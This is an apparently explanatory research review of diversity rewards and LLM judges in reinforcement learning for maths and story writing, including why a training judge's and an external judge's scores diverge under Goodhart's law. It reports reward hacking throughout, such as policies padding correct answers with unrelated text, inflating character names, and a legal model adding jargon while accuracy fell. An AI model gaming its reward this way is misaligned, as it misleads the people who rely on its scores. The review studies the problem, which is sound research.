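Training against the Qwen judge probably contributed to the gap, but the experiment can't show how much. Lee and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned that particular judge's preferences. But in their data, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 disagree in much the same way about another policy, even though neither model supplied any of that policy's reward.

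### The gap for each policy

Subtracting the Qwen judge's coverage score from GPT-5.2's gives the judge gap for each policy:

| Policy | GPT-5.2 minus Qwen | Change from base | Change from plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.27 | | |
| Plain GRPO | +0.08 | −0.19 | |
| Sqrt | −0.23 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sqrt+prior | −0.29 | −0.56 | −0.37 |
| Linear | −0.22 | −0.49 | −0.30 |

The main evidence for the researchers' explanation is that the gap changed sign in all three runs with the judge's bonus but not under plain GRPO. But the gap also moved in the same direction under plain GRPO, by more than a third as much as in each of the other three runs. That leaves a shift of 0.30 to 0.37 to attribute to the bonus.

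A fixed difference in strictness can't explain a gap that changes sign.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used similar reasoning in *Rubric Dropout*, where they trained models to answer medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger external judge scored the same answers. The researchers checked whether the external judge's score fell while the training judge's score rose, and ignored the size of the gap. A fixed bias in either judge could create a gap, but it couldn't make the scores move in opposite directions. They acknowledge that this test alone can't rule out an external judge "whose errors change with the policy". The same objection applies to Lee and colleagues' experiment.

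Chance is a less likely explanation. Lee and colleagues report only one run per formula, but the three formulas reward nearly the same thing, so the runs are almost repeats of one experiment. Their gaps are within about 0.07 of each other. If the gap varied between seeds as much as GPT-5.2's scores for plain GRPO did, the average gap with the bonus would still be more than three standard deviations below the gap for plain GRPO. The three runs would be weaker evidence if they all used the same seed, and the paper doesn't say whether they did.

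The reversal came within the first few steps, but the policy could still have learned to exploit the judge by then. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with judges that didn't see the correct answers, and measured how many steps it took for a judge's rate of accepting wrong answers to rise 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. The averages for different pairs of judge and policy ranged from 13 to 49 steps, or about 800 to 3,100 rollouts at 64 per step. Lee and colleagues' policy produced 1,024 rollouts per step, so it reached the same numbers in about one to three steps. The comparison is rough because Wang's learning rate was three times as high.

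### Two judges that gave no reward

The strongest rival explanation is that any two judges can start to disagree when a policy's writing changes, whatever reward caused the change. They may apply the same instructions similarly to a base model's solutions but differently to a trained model's.

Lee and colleagues published scores that bear on this. To check that their findings didn't depend on GPT-5.2, they had Claude Sonnet 5 score the base model and four policies trained without a judge's diversity bonus. One was plain GRPO, and the others had rewards for varied wording, varied equations or distance between embeddings:

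| Policy | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.2 minus Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.302 | 2.129 | +0.17 |
| Plain GRPO | 1.786 | 1.791 | −0.01 |
| Embedding distance | 1.853 | 1.766 | +0.09 |
| Varied wording | 1.519 | 1.756 | −0.24 |
| Varied equations | 1.884 | 1.712 | +0.17 |

For the policy rewarded for varied wording, diversity fell by 34% according to GPT-5.2 and by 18% according to Claude. These figures are close to the 38% and 18% from the Sqrt run, and the order of the two judges reversed in both runs. Lee and colleagues don't make this comparison, which combines two of their tables. A reversal between two judges therefore doesn't prove that a policy was trained against one of them.

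GPT-5.2's scores may be more sensitive to the changes that training brings. Under plain GRPO, the Qwen judge and Claude both recorded a 16% fall in diversity, while GPT-5.2 recorded 22%. Claude's scores for the four trained policies are all within 0.08 of each other, but GPT-5.2's span 0.37. So part of the difference between 38% and 18% could come from GPT-5.2 rather than from anything the policy learned about the Qwen judge. GPT-5.2 might be detecting losses that the others miss, or wrongly treating different approaches in the trained policies' solutions as the same.

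The rival explanation also has weaknesses. It relies mostly on one policy, which was unusually narrow for its kind. GPT-5.2 gave that policy 1.519, while three seeds with the same reward averaged 1.613 (standard deviation 0.088). GPT-5.2 still gave higher scores than Claude to the policies trained with the rewards for equations and embedding distance. Only one of the four policies trained without the judge's bonus shows a clear reversal, compared with all three trained with it.

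Both explanations could also be partly right. The policy rewarded for varied wording may have learned to rephrase its solutions in ways that Claude wrongly counts as new approaches. A policy trained on the Qwen judge's bonus could learn to do the same. In that case, training against the judge would have caused the gap, but by teaching the policy to exploit a weakness that several judges share rather than one specific to the Qwen judge.

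### Differences between the judges

The two judges differ in their use of reasoning as well as in their underlying models. Lee and colleagues let the Qwen judge reason before it answered but turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2, because extra reasoning had hardly improved its results. A judge that reasons at length might find more grounds for treating two solutions as different, especially when a policy has started to vary its wording. Running the Qwen judge without reasoning on the same solutions would show whether reasoning contributes to the gap.

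It is also unclear which judge is more accurate on the trained policies' solutions, because the researchers didn't check either judge against human ratings of them. The scores show that the judges disagree after training, but we can conclude that real diversity fell as far as GPT-5.2's scores indicate only if we assume that GPT-5.2 stayed accurate.

The effect of the policy's size is also unknown, because the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with the other diversity rewards but not with the judge's bonus.

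### Add a third judge

The easiest test would be to have Claude sort the solutions from the three existing policies trained with the judge's bonus. If those policies had learned preferences peculiar to the Qwen judge, Claude's scores should be close to GPT-5.2's, between 1.4 and 1.5. Scores around 1.7 would match the Qwen judge's and suggest either that Claude and the Qwen judge share a weakness or that GPT-5.2 is unusually sensitive.

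The Qwen judge could also sort the solutions from the policy rewarded for varied wording. If its score were much higher than GPT-5.2's 1.519, the two judges' scores would differ even for a policy trained against neither. Neither test should cost much, since sorting one policy's solutions with GPT-5.2 cost the researchers about $7.

A test of whether training against the judge caused the gap would need all the judges to sort the same solutions. In *Autorubric* (2026), a trained model improved by 0.039 according to its training judge and by 0.023 according to an independent one. But the researchers generated new responses for the independent judge, so they couldn't separate the effect of changing the judge from that of changing the responses.

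More than one extra judge would be better still. *ProactBench* (2026) reports scores from three judges on the same conversations. A GPT-5.4 judge ranked GPT-5.5 first overall, while judges from two other companies ranked a Qwen model first.

### Ask people to label the final solutions

Human labels would show which judge made more mistakes. The most informative pairs would be those that one judge separated and the other grouped together. Annotators should see pairs from the base model, plain GRPO, the wording reward and the judge's bonus, without knowing which policy wrote them.

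If the policy exploited the Qwen judge, that judge's share of wrong separations should rise most in the runs that used its bonus. If GPT-5.2 caused the gap, it should increasingly group together solutions that people consider different. Each pair of solutions would need more than two annotators, at least in geometry and in counting and probability, where the original annotators often disagreed.

### Exchange the judges' roles

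Researchers could also train a policy with GPT-5.2's bonus and use the Qwen judge as the external one. GPT-5.2 should then report the smaller loss if policies learn their training judge's preferences, but still report the larger one if it is just more sensitive. Lee and colleagues spent $7 per policy on up to 1,350 sorting tasks, so a training run might cost around $100 at the same prices. It would cost more with the immediate answers that training requires.

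Other researchers have changed only the training judge, with mixed results. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model with five judges and identical rubrics. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge, averaged over five seeds. In *QUBRIC* (2026), however, three training judges produced policies of similar quality.

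*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question more directly. It compares a weaker and a stronger training judge, used under the same settings, with a panel of three external judges. The share of newly awarded credit that all three external judges rejected grew during training only with the weaker judge. If judges always disagreed more as a policy changed, that share should have grown with both.

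An even more precise test would change only the part of the reward on which two judges disagree. Kim and Choi (2026) did this in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* with small models that wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge's instructions said that it loved a particular animal. Each run had a partner with the same starting weights and prompts but a different animal in the judge's instructions. The trained model sometimes came to prefer its judge's animal.

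The pairing mattered because most of the change had nothing to do with the animals. The change common to both runs had a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect Kim and Choi were looking for. They detected this effect in 17 of 46 usable settings at a 5% false-discovery rate. In two settings, they then replaced each judge's score with the average of the two judges' scores. The model changed just as much overall, but it no longer picked up the preference.

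The same method would work for the diversity bonus. Both judges would sort every group of rollouts, and each rollout would receive the average of its two bonuses. If preferences peculiar to the Qwen judge caused the gap, the gap should be smaller than it is after training on that judge's bonus alone.

### Shuffle the bonuses

A last control would keep the Qwen judge's sorting of the rollouts but randomly shuffle the resulting bonuses among the correct rollouts to each problem. A solution's bonus would then not depend on its text, so the policy could not learn how the judge sorts solutions. If the gap still reversed, the judge's sorting could not be the cause.

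That outcome is possible because the bonus also causes updates on problems that the policy always solves, and even random rewards can change a model considerably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The training algorithm's cap on updates may amplify habits the model already has. Lee and colleagues' policy also belongs to the Qwen2.5 family.

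The shuffled run would have to start from the same base model as the original. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model on the same rollouts and the same random rewards, and got different results.

In Wang's experiment, a control changed the interpretation of the results. Accuracy on new problems hardly improved under any of the judges. Wang then repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller one still showed no clear improvement, so its lack of progress could not be attributed to the judges.

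Giving the training judge a known fault would also help. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with judges of answer quality. Here, for example, the Qwen judge's instructions could tell it to treat a final check as a new approach. If the policy then added more final checks, that would show that the policy can learn a judge's faults from this kind of bonus, though not that it did so in the original runs.

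The judge-bonus runs appear to have no published replications or replies. In July 2026, the discussion page for Lee and colleagues' paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, contained only an introductory comment and an automated list of similar papers. The researchers have released their code and data, but that page linked to no trained models. Anyone without the original policies would have to train new ones. The researchers trained theirs on two A100 graphics processors.

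## Have other rewards for diversity kept approaches varied?

The results are mixed. Lee and colleagues tested rewards for varied wording, equations or embeddings on mathematics, and these did not keep approaches varied. Hu, Wang and colleagues report better results from a reward that uses a judge, but they did not have an external judge count the approaches. The best evidence from human raters comes from story writing, where the judge's reward was only one part of the training.

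### Rewards that use no judge

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, introduced a method called DQO, which rewards a policy for spreading its answers out in embedding space. For each group of answers to one prompt, it works like this:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of length 1. Answers with similar meanings point in similar directions.
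2. The dot products of all pairs of vectors form a similarity matrix, L.
3. The determinant of L measures the group's diversity. It equals the squared volume of the shape the vectors span, so it is 0 if two answers have the same vector.
4. The policy earns its usual reward for quality plus a weighted bonus, the logarithm of the determinant.

The logarithm of a number near 0 is a large negative number, which made training unstable. The researchers therefore add the identity matrix to L before taking the determinant. Each answer gets credit for what it adds to the group, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the determinant with that answer and the determinant without it. For two answers with similarity c, the credit is log((4 − c²)/2), which is 0.41 for a duplicate (c = 1) and 0.69 for an unrelated answer (c = 0).

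A simpler bonus is the average distance between answers, but a policy can get a high average by alternating between two very different ones. Chen and colleagues showed this by training models to recommend a city to visit and then asking each model 100 times. The model trained with plain GRPO named Tokyo 97 times, and the one trained with the average-distance bonus named New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The model trained with the determinant named eleven cities, although three of them made up 86 of its answers.

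DIVER, the framework that Lee and colleagues later used for their judge's bonus, originally had two other bonuses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues based the first, textual diversity, on BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. A rollout's textual diversity is the average of 1 − BLEU between it and each other rollout in the group. The second, equational diversity, is the fraction of a rollout's formulas that appear in no other rollout. A solution with five formulas, two of them unique to it, scores 0.4.

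Lee and colleagues trained policies with all three bonuses and had GPT-5.2 count the approaches. The table adds their repeated runs and their seven-billion-parameter policies to the single runs described earlier. The scores for the trained 3B policies are averages over three seeds, and coverage is Cov@16 throughout:

| Policy | Coverage, 3B | Pass@32, 3B | Coverage, 7B | Pass@32, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
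| Base model | 2.302 | 60.3% | 1.956 | 66.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 65.1% | 1.761 | 71.7% |
| DQO | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 63.0% | 1.508 | 66.2% |
| DIVER, textual | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 66.5% | 1.524 | 72.2% |
| DIVER, equational | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 65.2% | 1.573 | 71.1% |

Every trained policy had lower coverage than its base model. At the smaller model size, no bonus made a clear difference compared with plain GRPO. At the larger size, all three policies trained with a bonus scored 11% to 14% below plain GRPO, though with only one run each.

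Longer training didn't help much: after 200 steps instead of 100, coverage was 1.450 with plain GRPO and 1.453 with DIVER's textual bonus. Coverage was higher with DQO, at 1.587, but single-attempt accuracy was only 25.9%, compared with 31.4% for plain GRPO. DQO may have preserved more approaches partly because the policy learned less.

### More ways to write the same solution

DIVER preserved the textual and equational diversity it rewarded, but coverage fell during training. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the source of the variety, studying steps 25 to 100, when both diversity measures were rising.

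Textual diversity is an average over pairs of solutions, so they could split it into pairs that share an approach and pairs that don't:

TD = α × (distance within approaches) + (1 − α) × (distance between approaches)

Here α is the fraction of pairs that share an approach. Suppose α rises from 60% to 70% because the policy relies on fewer approaches, while the distance within approaches grows from 0.50 to 0.60 and the distance between approaches grows from 0.70 to 0.72. Textual diversity still rises from 0.58 to about 0.64, so the policy receives a larger diversity reward even though its approaches have become less varied.

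In the actual run, 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity came from greater distance between solutions that shared an approach. Among sets of four solutions, equational diversity rose sharply in those with a single approach and stayed fairly stable in those with two. GPT-5.2 classified which solutions shared an approach, so the exact percentage depends on its threshold for counting two approaches as the same.

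The rewarded score diverged from coverage even though it came from a formula for word overlap, which has no judge-specific preferences for a policy to learn. This makes the results relevant to the runs with the judge's bonus.

### Correct answers followed by padding

Chen and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K with an answer check and a diversity bonus, and the model learned a cruder way to earn the bonus. It gave the correct answer first, which secured the reward for correctness, and then added irrelevant text that made its response look different from the others. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins and then began a multiple-choice question about the last digits of powers of five.

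They tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that unrelated text would earn less. The model then padded its answers with text that looked related. For example, after solving a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up and solved a second problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog.

DIVER's rule of giving the bonus only to correct rollouts wouldn't stop this padding, because the answers were correct. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model that grades the whole response, and they report that the padding did not occur. DQO's published results on mathematics therefore relied on a training judge for quality, even though its diversity bonus doesn't need one.

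They measured the results with word overlap, pass@k and GPT-4o-mini as a judge of diversity. For GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini gave the DQO model 0.5 out of 1 and the GRPO model 0.2. Its explanation was mostly about phrasing, such as how often the GRPO model's solutions began the same way. People also compared the two models' responses to 18 prompts, and on average rated DQO's as more diverse for 17 of them and the two as equally diverse for the other. Only five prompts came from each task (three for summarisation), and the raters judged diversity in general rather than approaches to a problem. So these results are compatible with the fall in coverage that Lee and colleagues measured.

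### Rewarding rare strategies

*Rewarding the Rare* looks like a counterexample to Lee and colleagues' result, because it uses a judge's groupings as part of the training signal and reports more variety. Hu, Wang and colleagues use a larger model from the policy's family as the judge, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the policy Qwen2.5-7B. The judge reads all eight rollouts for a problem, right and wrong, and sorts them by strategy.

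This method uses the judge's sorting later in the calculation than Lee and colleagues' runs do. GRPO first computes each rollout's advantage from correctness alone. The method then divides that advantage by f^α, where f is the number of rollouts in the same cluster and α is a setting between 0 and 1. A correct rollout with a rare strategy keeps its full advantage, while one with a common strategy loses part of it.

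This difference in timing changes which problems the judge can influence. The table compares the two methods for a group of eight, using the Sqrt bonus for the first and α = 0.5 for the second. It assumes that the judge puts wrong rollouts in clusters of their own, and it uses verl's standard deviation for both:

| Correct rollouts | Bonus added to reward (Lee and colleagues) | Advantage divided by √f (Hu, Wang and colleagues) |
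|---|---|---|
| Eight, split 7 and 1 | +2.47 for the lone rollout, −0.35 for the rest | 0 for all |
| Four, split 3 and 1 | +0.99 for the lone rollout, +0.92 for the rest | +0.94 for the lone rollout, +0.54 for the rest |

When every rollout is correct, the advantages are all 0 and dividing them leaves them at 0, so the judge has no effect. In Lee and colleagues' runs, the judge mattered most on those problems. Dividing an advantage also never changes its sign, so if the judge wrongly puts an unusual solution in the large cluster, training reinforces that solution less but doesn't discourage it.

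These are plausible reasons why the method might be harder to exploit, though neither team tested them. On problems it solves only some of the time, a policy could still gain by making a routine solution look unusual. Oddly, the formula also shrinks the penalty for wrong rollouts in large clusters, so training discourages a common mistake less than a rare one.

The judge's instruction to separate only completely distinct strategies may also matter, because it makes small changes less likely to earn a reward than a finer sorting would.

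### What the researchers measured

Hu, Wang and colleagues report pass@k for up to 256 attempts per problem, and they summarise each curve by its average height, which they call AUC@K. Here are some of the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Starting model | GRPO | Rare strategies rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, up to 64 attempts | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| Physics olympiad problems, up to 64 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
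| Medical cases, up to 64 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics), up to 256 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The new method beats plain GRPO in every row, by a lot on AIME but only slightly on the medical cases. In the last row it only matches the model that training started from. The table has no error bars, so the smallest differences could be noise.

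The researchers also checked for variety by hand on 20 AIME problems. For each problem, they collected human solutions, typically three to five, and merged those that shared a core idea. They sampled 32 rollouts from each model and counted how many of the human methods appeared among the correct rollouts. The trained model and the starting model covered the same number of methods on 16 problems, and the trained model covered more on the other four. On one geometry problem, the trained model found all five human methods, while the starting model found two.

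People made this comparison using human solutions, so the result doesn't depend on the judge that supplied the training signal. It is also the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found, which was that every trained policy was less varied than its base model. But the comparison covered only four problems, and if the two models were equally varied, one would still appear more varied on all four about one time in eight.

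The comparison also mixes variety with accuracy. A model that solves a hard problem in only two of its 32 attempts can't show more than two methods, however varied the attempts are. If training raised the number of correct attempts, that alone could raise the count of methods. Coverage avoids this problem by always comparing the same number of correct rollouts. Hu, Wang and colleagues also didn't count methods for the policy trained with plain GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding rare strategies.

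### Why pass@k can't settle it

Pass@k has an advantage here because it needs no judge of diversity. When answers are checked, a policy can't raise it by rephrasing its solutions. But pass@k rose in the runs with the judge's bonus even as coverage fell, because it also depends on things other than variety.

A higher pass@32 doesn't show that a policy uses more approaches to each problem. Suppose two policies are each right half the time. One always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@32 is 50%. The other solves every problem in half of its attempts, so its pass@32 is almost 100%. The second policy does better because its successes are spread over more problems, but it could still use a single approach to each one.

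In Lee and colleagues' 7B policies, too, DIVER's textual bonus led to slightly higher pass@32 than plain GRPO (72.2% against 71.7%) but 13% lower coverage. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%. Hardly any GSM8K problems passed Lee and colleagues' filter for having several approaches, so new approaches probably explain little of the gain.

The same caution applies to DIVER's original results. Hu, Zhang and colleagues report a pass@32 of 50.0% on AIME 2025. That is 6.7 points, or two of the exam's 30 problems, better than Entropy-RL, a method that restrains updates that would make a policy's word choice too predictable. They also had a DeepSeek model rank the solutions from different methods, and it put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. They take this as a sign that their gains go beyond surface variation, but the model ranked solutions for qualities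 such as completeness and logical consistency, which solutions from a policy with only one approach could also have.

The dispute would be easier to settle if GPT-5.2 or another external judge counted the approaches in equal numbers of correct rollouts from Hu, Wang and colleagues' policy and from one trained with plain GRPO.

*Poly-EPO*, which also rewards a policy according to a judge's clusters, gives another reason to want such a check. Its policy sometimes learned to state an answer without any working, or to write unintelligible text, so the researchers told the judge to put all such rollouts in one separate cluster. This handles failures that are obvious enough to notice, but a readable solution that merely looks unusual would still go into an ordinary cluster.

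### A classifier of equivalent answers

For their method, DARLING, Li and colleagues replaced the general-purpose judge with a small classifier that they trained to detect whether two responses mean the same thing. A response's diversity score is the fraction of the other responses that the classifier labels as different from it. If two of four responses are equivalent and the other two differ from everything else, the equivalent responses score 2/3 each and the others score 1. Training combines this score with a quality score.

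Li and colleagues measured variety on competition mathematics with pass@k, which leaves the same doubt as in *Rewarding the Rare*. A classifier also counts as a training judge, because its errors affect the reward. Training it on examples of equivalent responses may make it more accurate on ordinary text, but that doesn't show how accurate it is on responses from a policy trained on its scores.

### Story writing

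*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) used a judge in a more restricted way. The judge labels each story with one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles, and extracts the names of characters and other entities. It doesn't decide how many kinds of story a group contains. The reward for each label is highest when the labels are spread evenly. With ten stories and three tones, the ideal split is 4, 3 and 3. If seven stories are somber, each of those earns 0.5 for tone, and if all ten are somber, none earns anything for tone.

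With a fixed list of labels, a policy can't earn a reward by getting the judge to assign ever more categories. Names have no fixed list, and the policy exploited this. Under the first version of the reward, it raised the number of different names in a group of ten stories from 28 to 62. The researchers then limited how much extra names could count, and the number fell to 26.

The evaluation used the same labels as the reward. Llama-3.1-8B's average diversity score rose from 0.378 to 0.705, but more than half of that gain came before the judge had given any reward. The researchers had first trained the model on 18 million tokens of fiction, which raised the score to 0.570. When they skipped the fiction and used the judge's reward alone, the score reached only 0.447 and the variety of tones didn't improve.

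They also tried the average distance between embeddings as the reward. This produced slightly more distance than using the judge's labels did (0.230 against 0.226), but the scores for tone and style were well below those after the fiction training. This resembles Lee and colleagues' results in mathematics, where the measure used as the reward did well and the others didn't.

In one of two checks involving people, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 85.4% of the genre, tone and style labels for 100 stories, while the annotators agreed with each other on 84.8%. The researchers do not say which model wrote these stories, so the check may not cover text from the trained policy.

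In the other check, three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. For diversity, the new model averaged 3.87, against 2.82 for a model trained with DQO and 2.95 for one trained with DDPO, a method that learns from pairs of human-written stories. Its quality rating was also the highest, at 4.02. Its diversity lead over DDPO was 10.5% by the judge's labels and 31% by the human ratings. The lead should have been smaller with human raters if the model had mainly learned to exploit its judge's errors. The researchers suspect it was larger partly because DDPO's stories were poor and people are reluctant to call bad stories diverse.

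The raters didn't see stories from the starting model, but the DQO model is a rough substitute because its diversity score of 0.380 was almost the same. They also didn't see stories from the model that received only the fiction training, so their ratings can't show how much the judge's reward contributed.

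## Why does training pull one judge's scores away from another's?

Training can raise the training judge's score by making the policy's outputs better, or by making them more like the outputs that judge overrates. Only the improvement in quality raises the score from an external judge that makes different mistakes, so that score rises less. The external judge's score falls when the policy learns to write outputs that the training judge scores highly but that are worse than what it wrote before.

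### How selection creates a gap

Suppose two judges score several outputs for the same prompt, and each score is the output's quality (q) plus that judge's own error (e):

s₁ = q + e₁

s₂ = q + e₂

Judge 1 is the training judge and judge 2 is the external judge. Before training, everything averages 0. Quality has a variance of 1, each judge's error has a variance of 0.5, and all three are independent. Training favours outputs with a high s₁, and its effect on s₂ follows in a few steps:

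1. The variance of judge 1's scores is Var(s₁) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
2. The covariance of the two scores is Cov(s₁, s₂) = 1, because quality is all they have in common.
3. The straight line that best predicts s₂ from s₁ has a slope of Cov(s₁, s₂) / Var(s₁) = 1 / 1.5, or two thirds.
4. If the scores are normally distributed, any selection based on s₁ alone therefore raises the average s₂ by two thirds as much as the average s₁.

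A gain of 1.5 on judge 1, the training judge, then corresponds to a gain of 1.0 on judge 2, the external judge. Picking the output that judge 1 scores highest out of six gives a gain of about 1.5 on judge 1. Outputs picked this way tend to be good, but judge 1 also tends to have overrated them. Judge 2's errors on the same outputs still average 0, so its scores don't include the extra 0.5.

The two judges in this example are equally accurate. If they swapped roles, the gap would be just as large in the other direction, so such a gap doesn't show that the training judge is worse.

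*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derived the equivalent fraction for quality itself, Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e₁)). This fraction is also two thirds here, so the external judge happens to report the true improvement.

### What shared errors change

The external judge reports the true improvement only because its errors are unrelated to the training judge's. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.25. The covariance of the scores rises to 1.25, and the external judge now credits 1.25 of the 1.5 points. Quality still rises by only 1.0:

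| Correlation of errors | Gain on training judge | Gain on external judge | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the judges agree perfectly and both overstate the improvement by half. A small judge gap can therefore mean either that the training judge is accurate or that the external judge makes the same mistakes, as judges built from similar data often do.

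Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can't distinguish the outputs' quality from error that all the judges share. Adding any pattern of numbers to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer check.

Averaging several judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If each judge's error has a variance of 0.5 and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten judges still has an error variance of 0.275, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.25.

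The fraction also has to come from outputs to the same prompt, since GRPO compares only those. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 prompts in which a judge's correlation with the reference labels across all prompts greatly overstated how well it chose among four answers to one prompt. Much of the agreement was about which prompts tend to get good answers.

### From a smaller gain to a fall

In the simple model, selecting on s₁ lowers s₂ only if the two scores have a negative covariance. The judges would then tend to rank outputs in opposite orders, and anyone who compared their scores before training would notice.

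This changes little if a judge's error depends on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out the case where quality has variance a, the error has variance b, and the two have covariance c. Quality then rises by (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) for each point gained in the judge's score. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fraction is positive for every possible c. It can be negative if the errors are large and tend to be higher for worse outputs. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each point gained lowers quality by a quarter of a point. But such a judge already tends to give higher scores to worse outputs before training, so it would fail an ordinary test.

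A fall after a successful test therefore needs outputs that the test missed. Take the two original judges again, with independent errors, but suppose that one output in 1,000 has a flaw that judge 1 mistakes for brilliance. These outputs have a quality of −2. Judge 2 gives them −2 on average, and judge 1 gives them 8. The table shows what happens when judge 1 picks its favourite from larger and larger sets:

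| Outputs to choose from | Average score from judge 1 | Average score from judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | −0.3 |

Mild selection works almost as well as it would without the flaw. But a set of 1,000 outputs contains a flawed one 63% of the time, and when it does, judge 1 always picks it. The flaw barely affects a test on ordinary outputs, where the slope from step 3 is 0.63 instead of 0.67.

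El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising for a judge's score depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. They distinguish a weak effect, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which the judge's largest errors coincide with the lowest quality, so expected quality falls towards its minimum as selection gets stricter.

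They also describe a benign case, in which quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more. The correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs then approaches 0, but quality keeps rising. A judge's scores can therefore lose their correlation with quality during training without making the outputs worse.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The law in these titles comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which this happens:

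- **Regressional:** the measure contains error, so selecting on it partly selects for error. The two-judge example works this way.
- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal share a cause, so changing one doesn't change the other. Informative answers tend to be longer, for instance, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
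- **Adversarial:** an agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to handle, because one can estimate the error in advance and discount the score. In the first example, a developer would multiply the training judge's gain by two thirds. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in typical outputs.

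### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured how a policy's quality changes as it trains on an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, optimised policies against these smaller models, and tracked the gold model's score. The smaller model is the training judge and the gold model is the external judge, except that the gold model is right by definition.

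The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the original ones, then these formulas fit the gold score:

- **Choosing the best of n answers:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

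They pointed out that selection on independent, well-behaved errors could not produce the fall, and they mainly blamed answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. They didn't test this cause separately, so it is an interpretation, but it fits their finding that β was smaller for larger reward models. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so policy size mattered less than one might expect.

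In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how much additional training data helps the smaller models. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

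Other remedies have limits too. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the one before. Reward models that reason before scoring do better on fixed tests, but this advantage shrinks or reverses once a policy trains on their scores.

Some recent runs had no useful early phase. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions while its reward rose. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon. The correlation between reward and correctness stayed near 0 during training, which could have been benign if accuracy had not also fallen.

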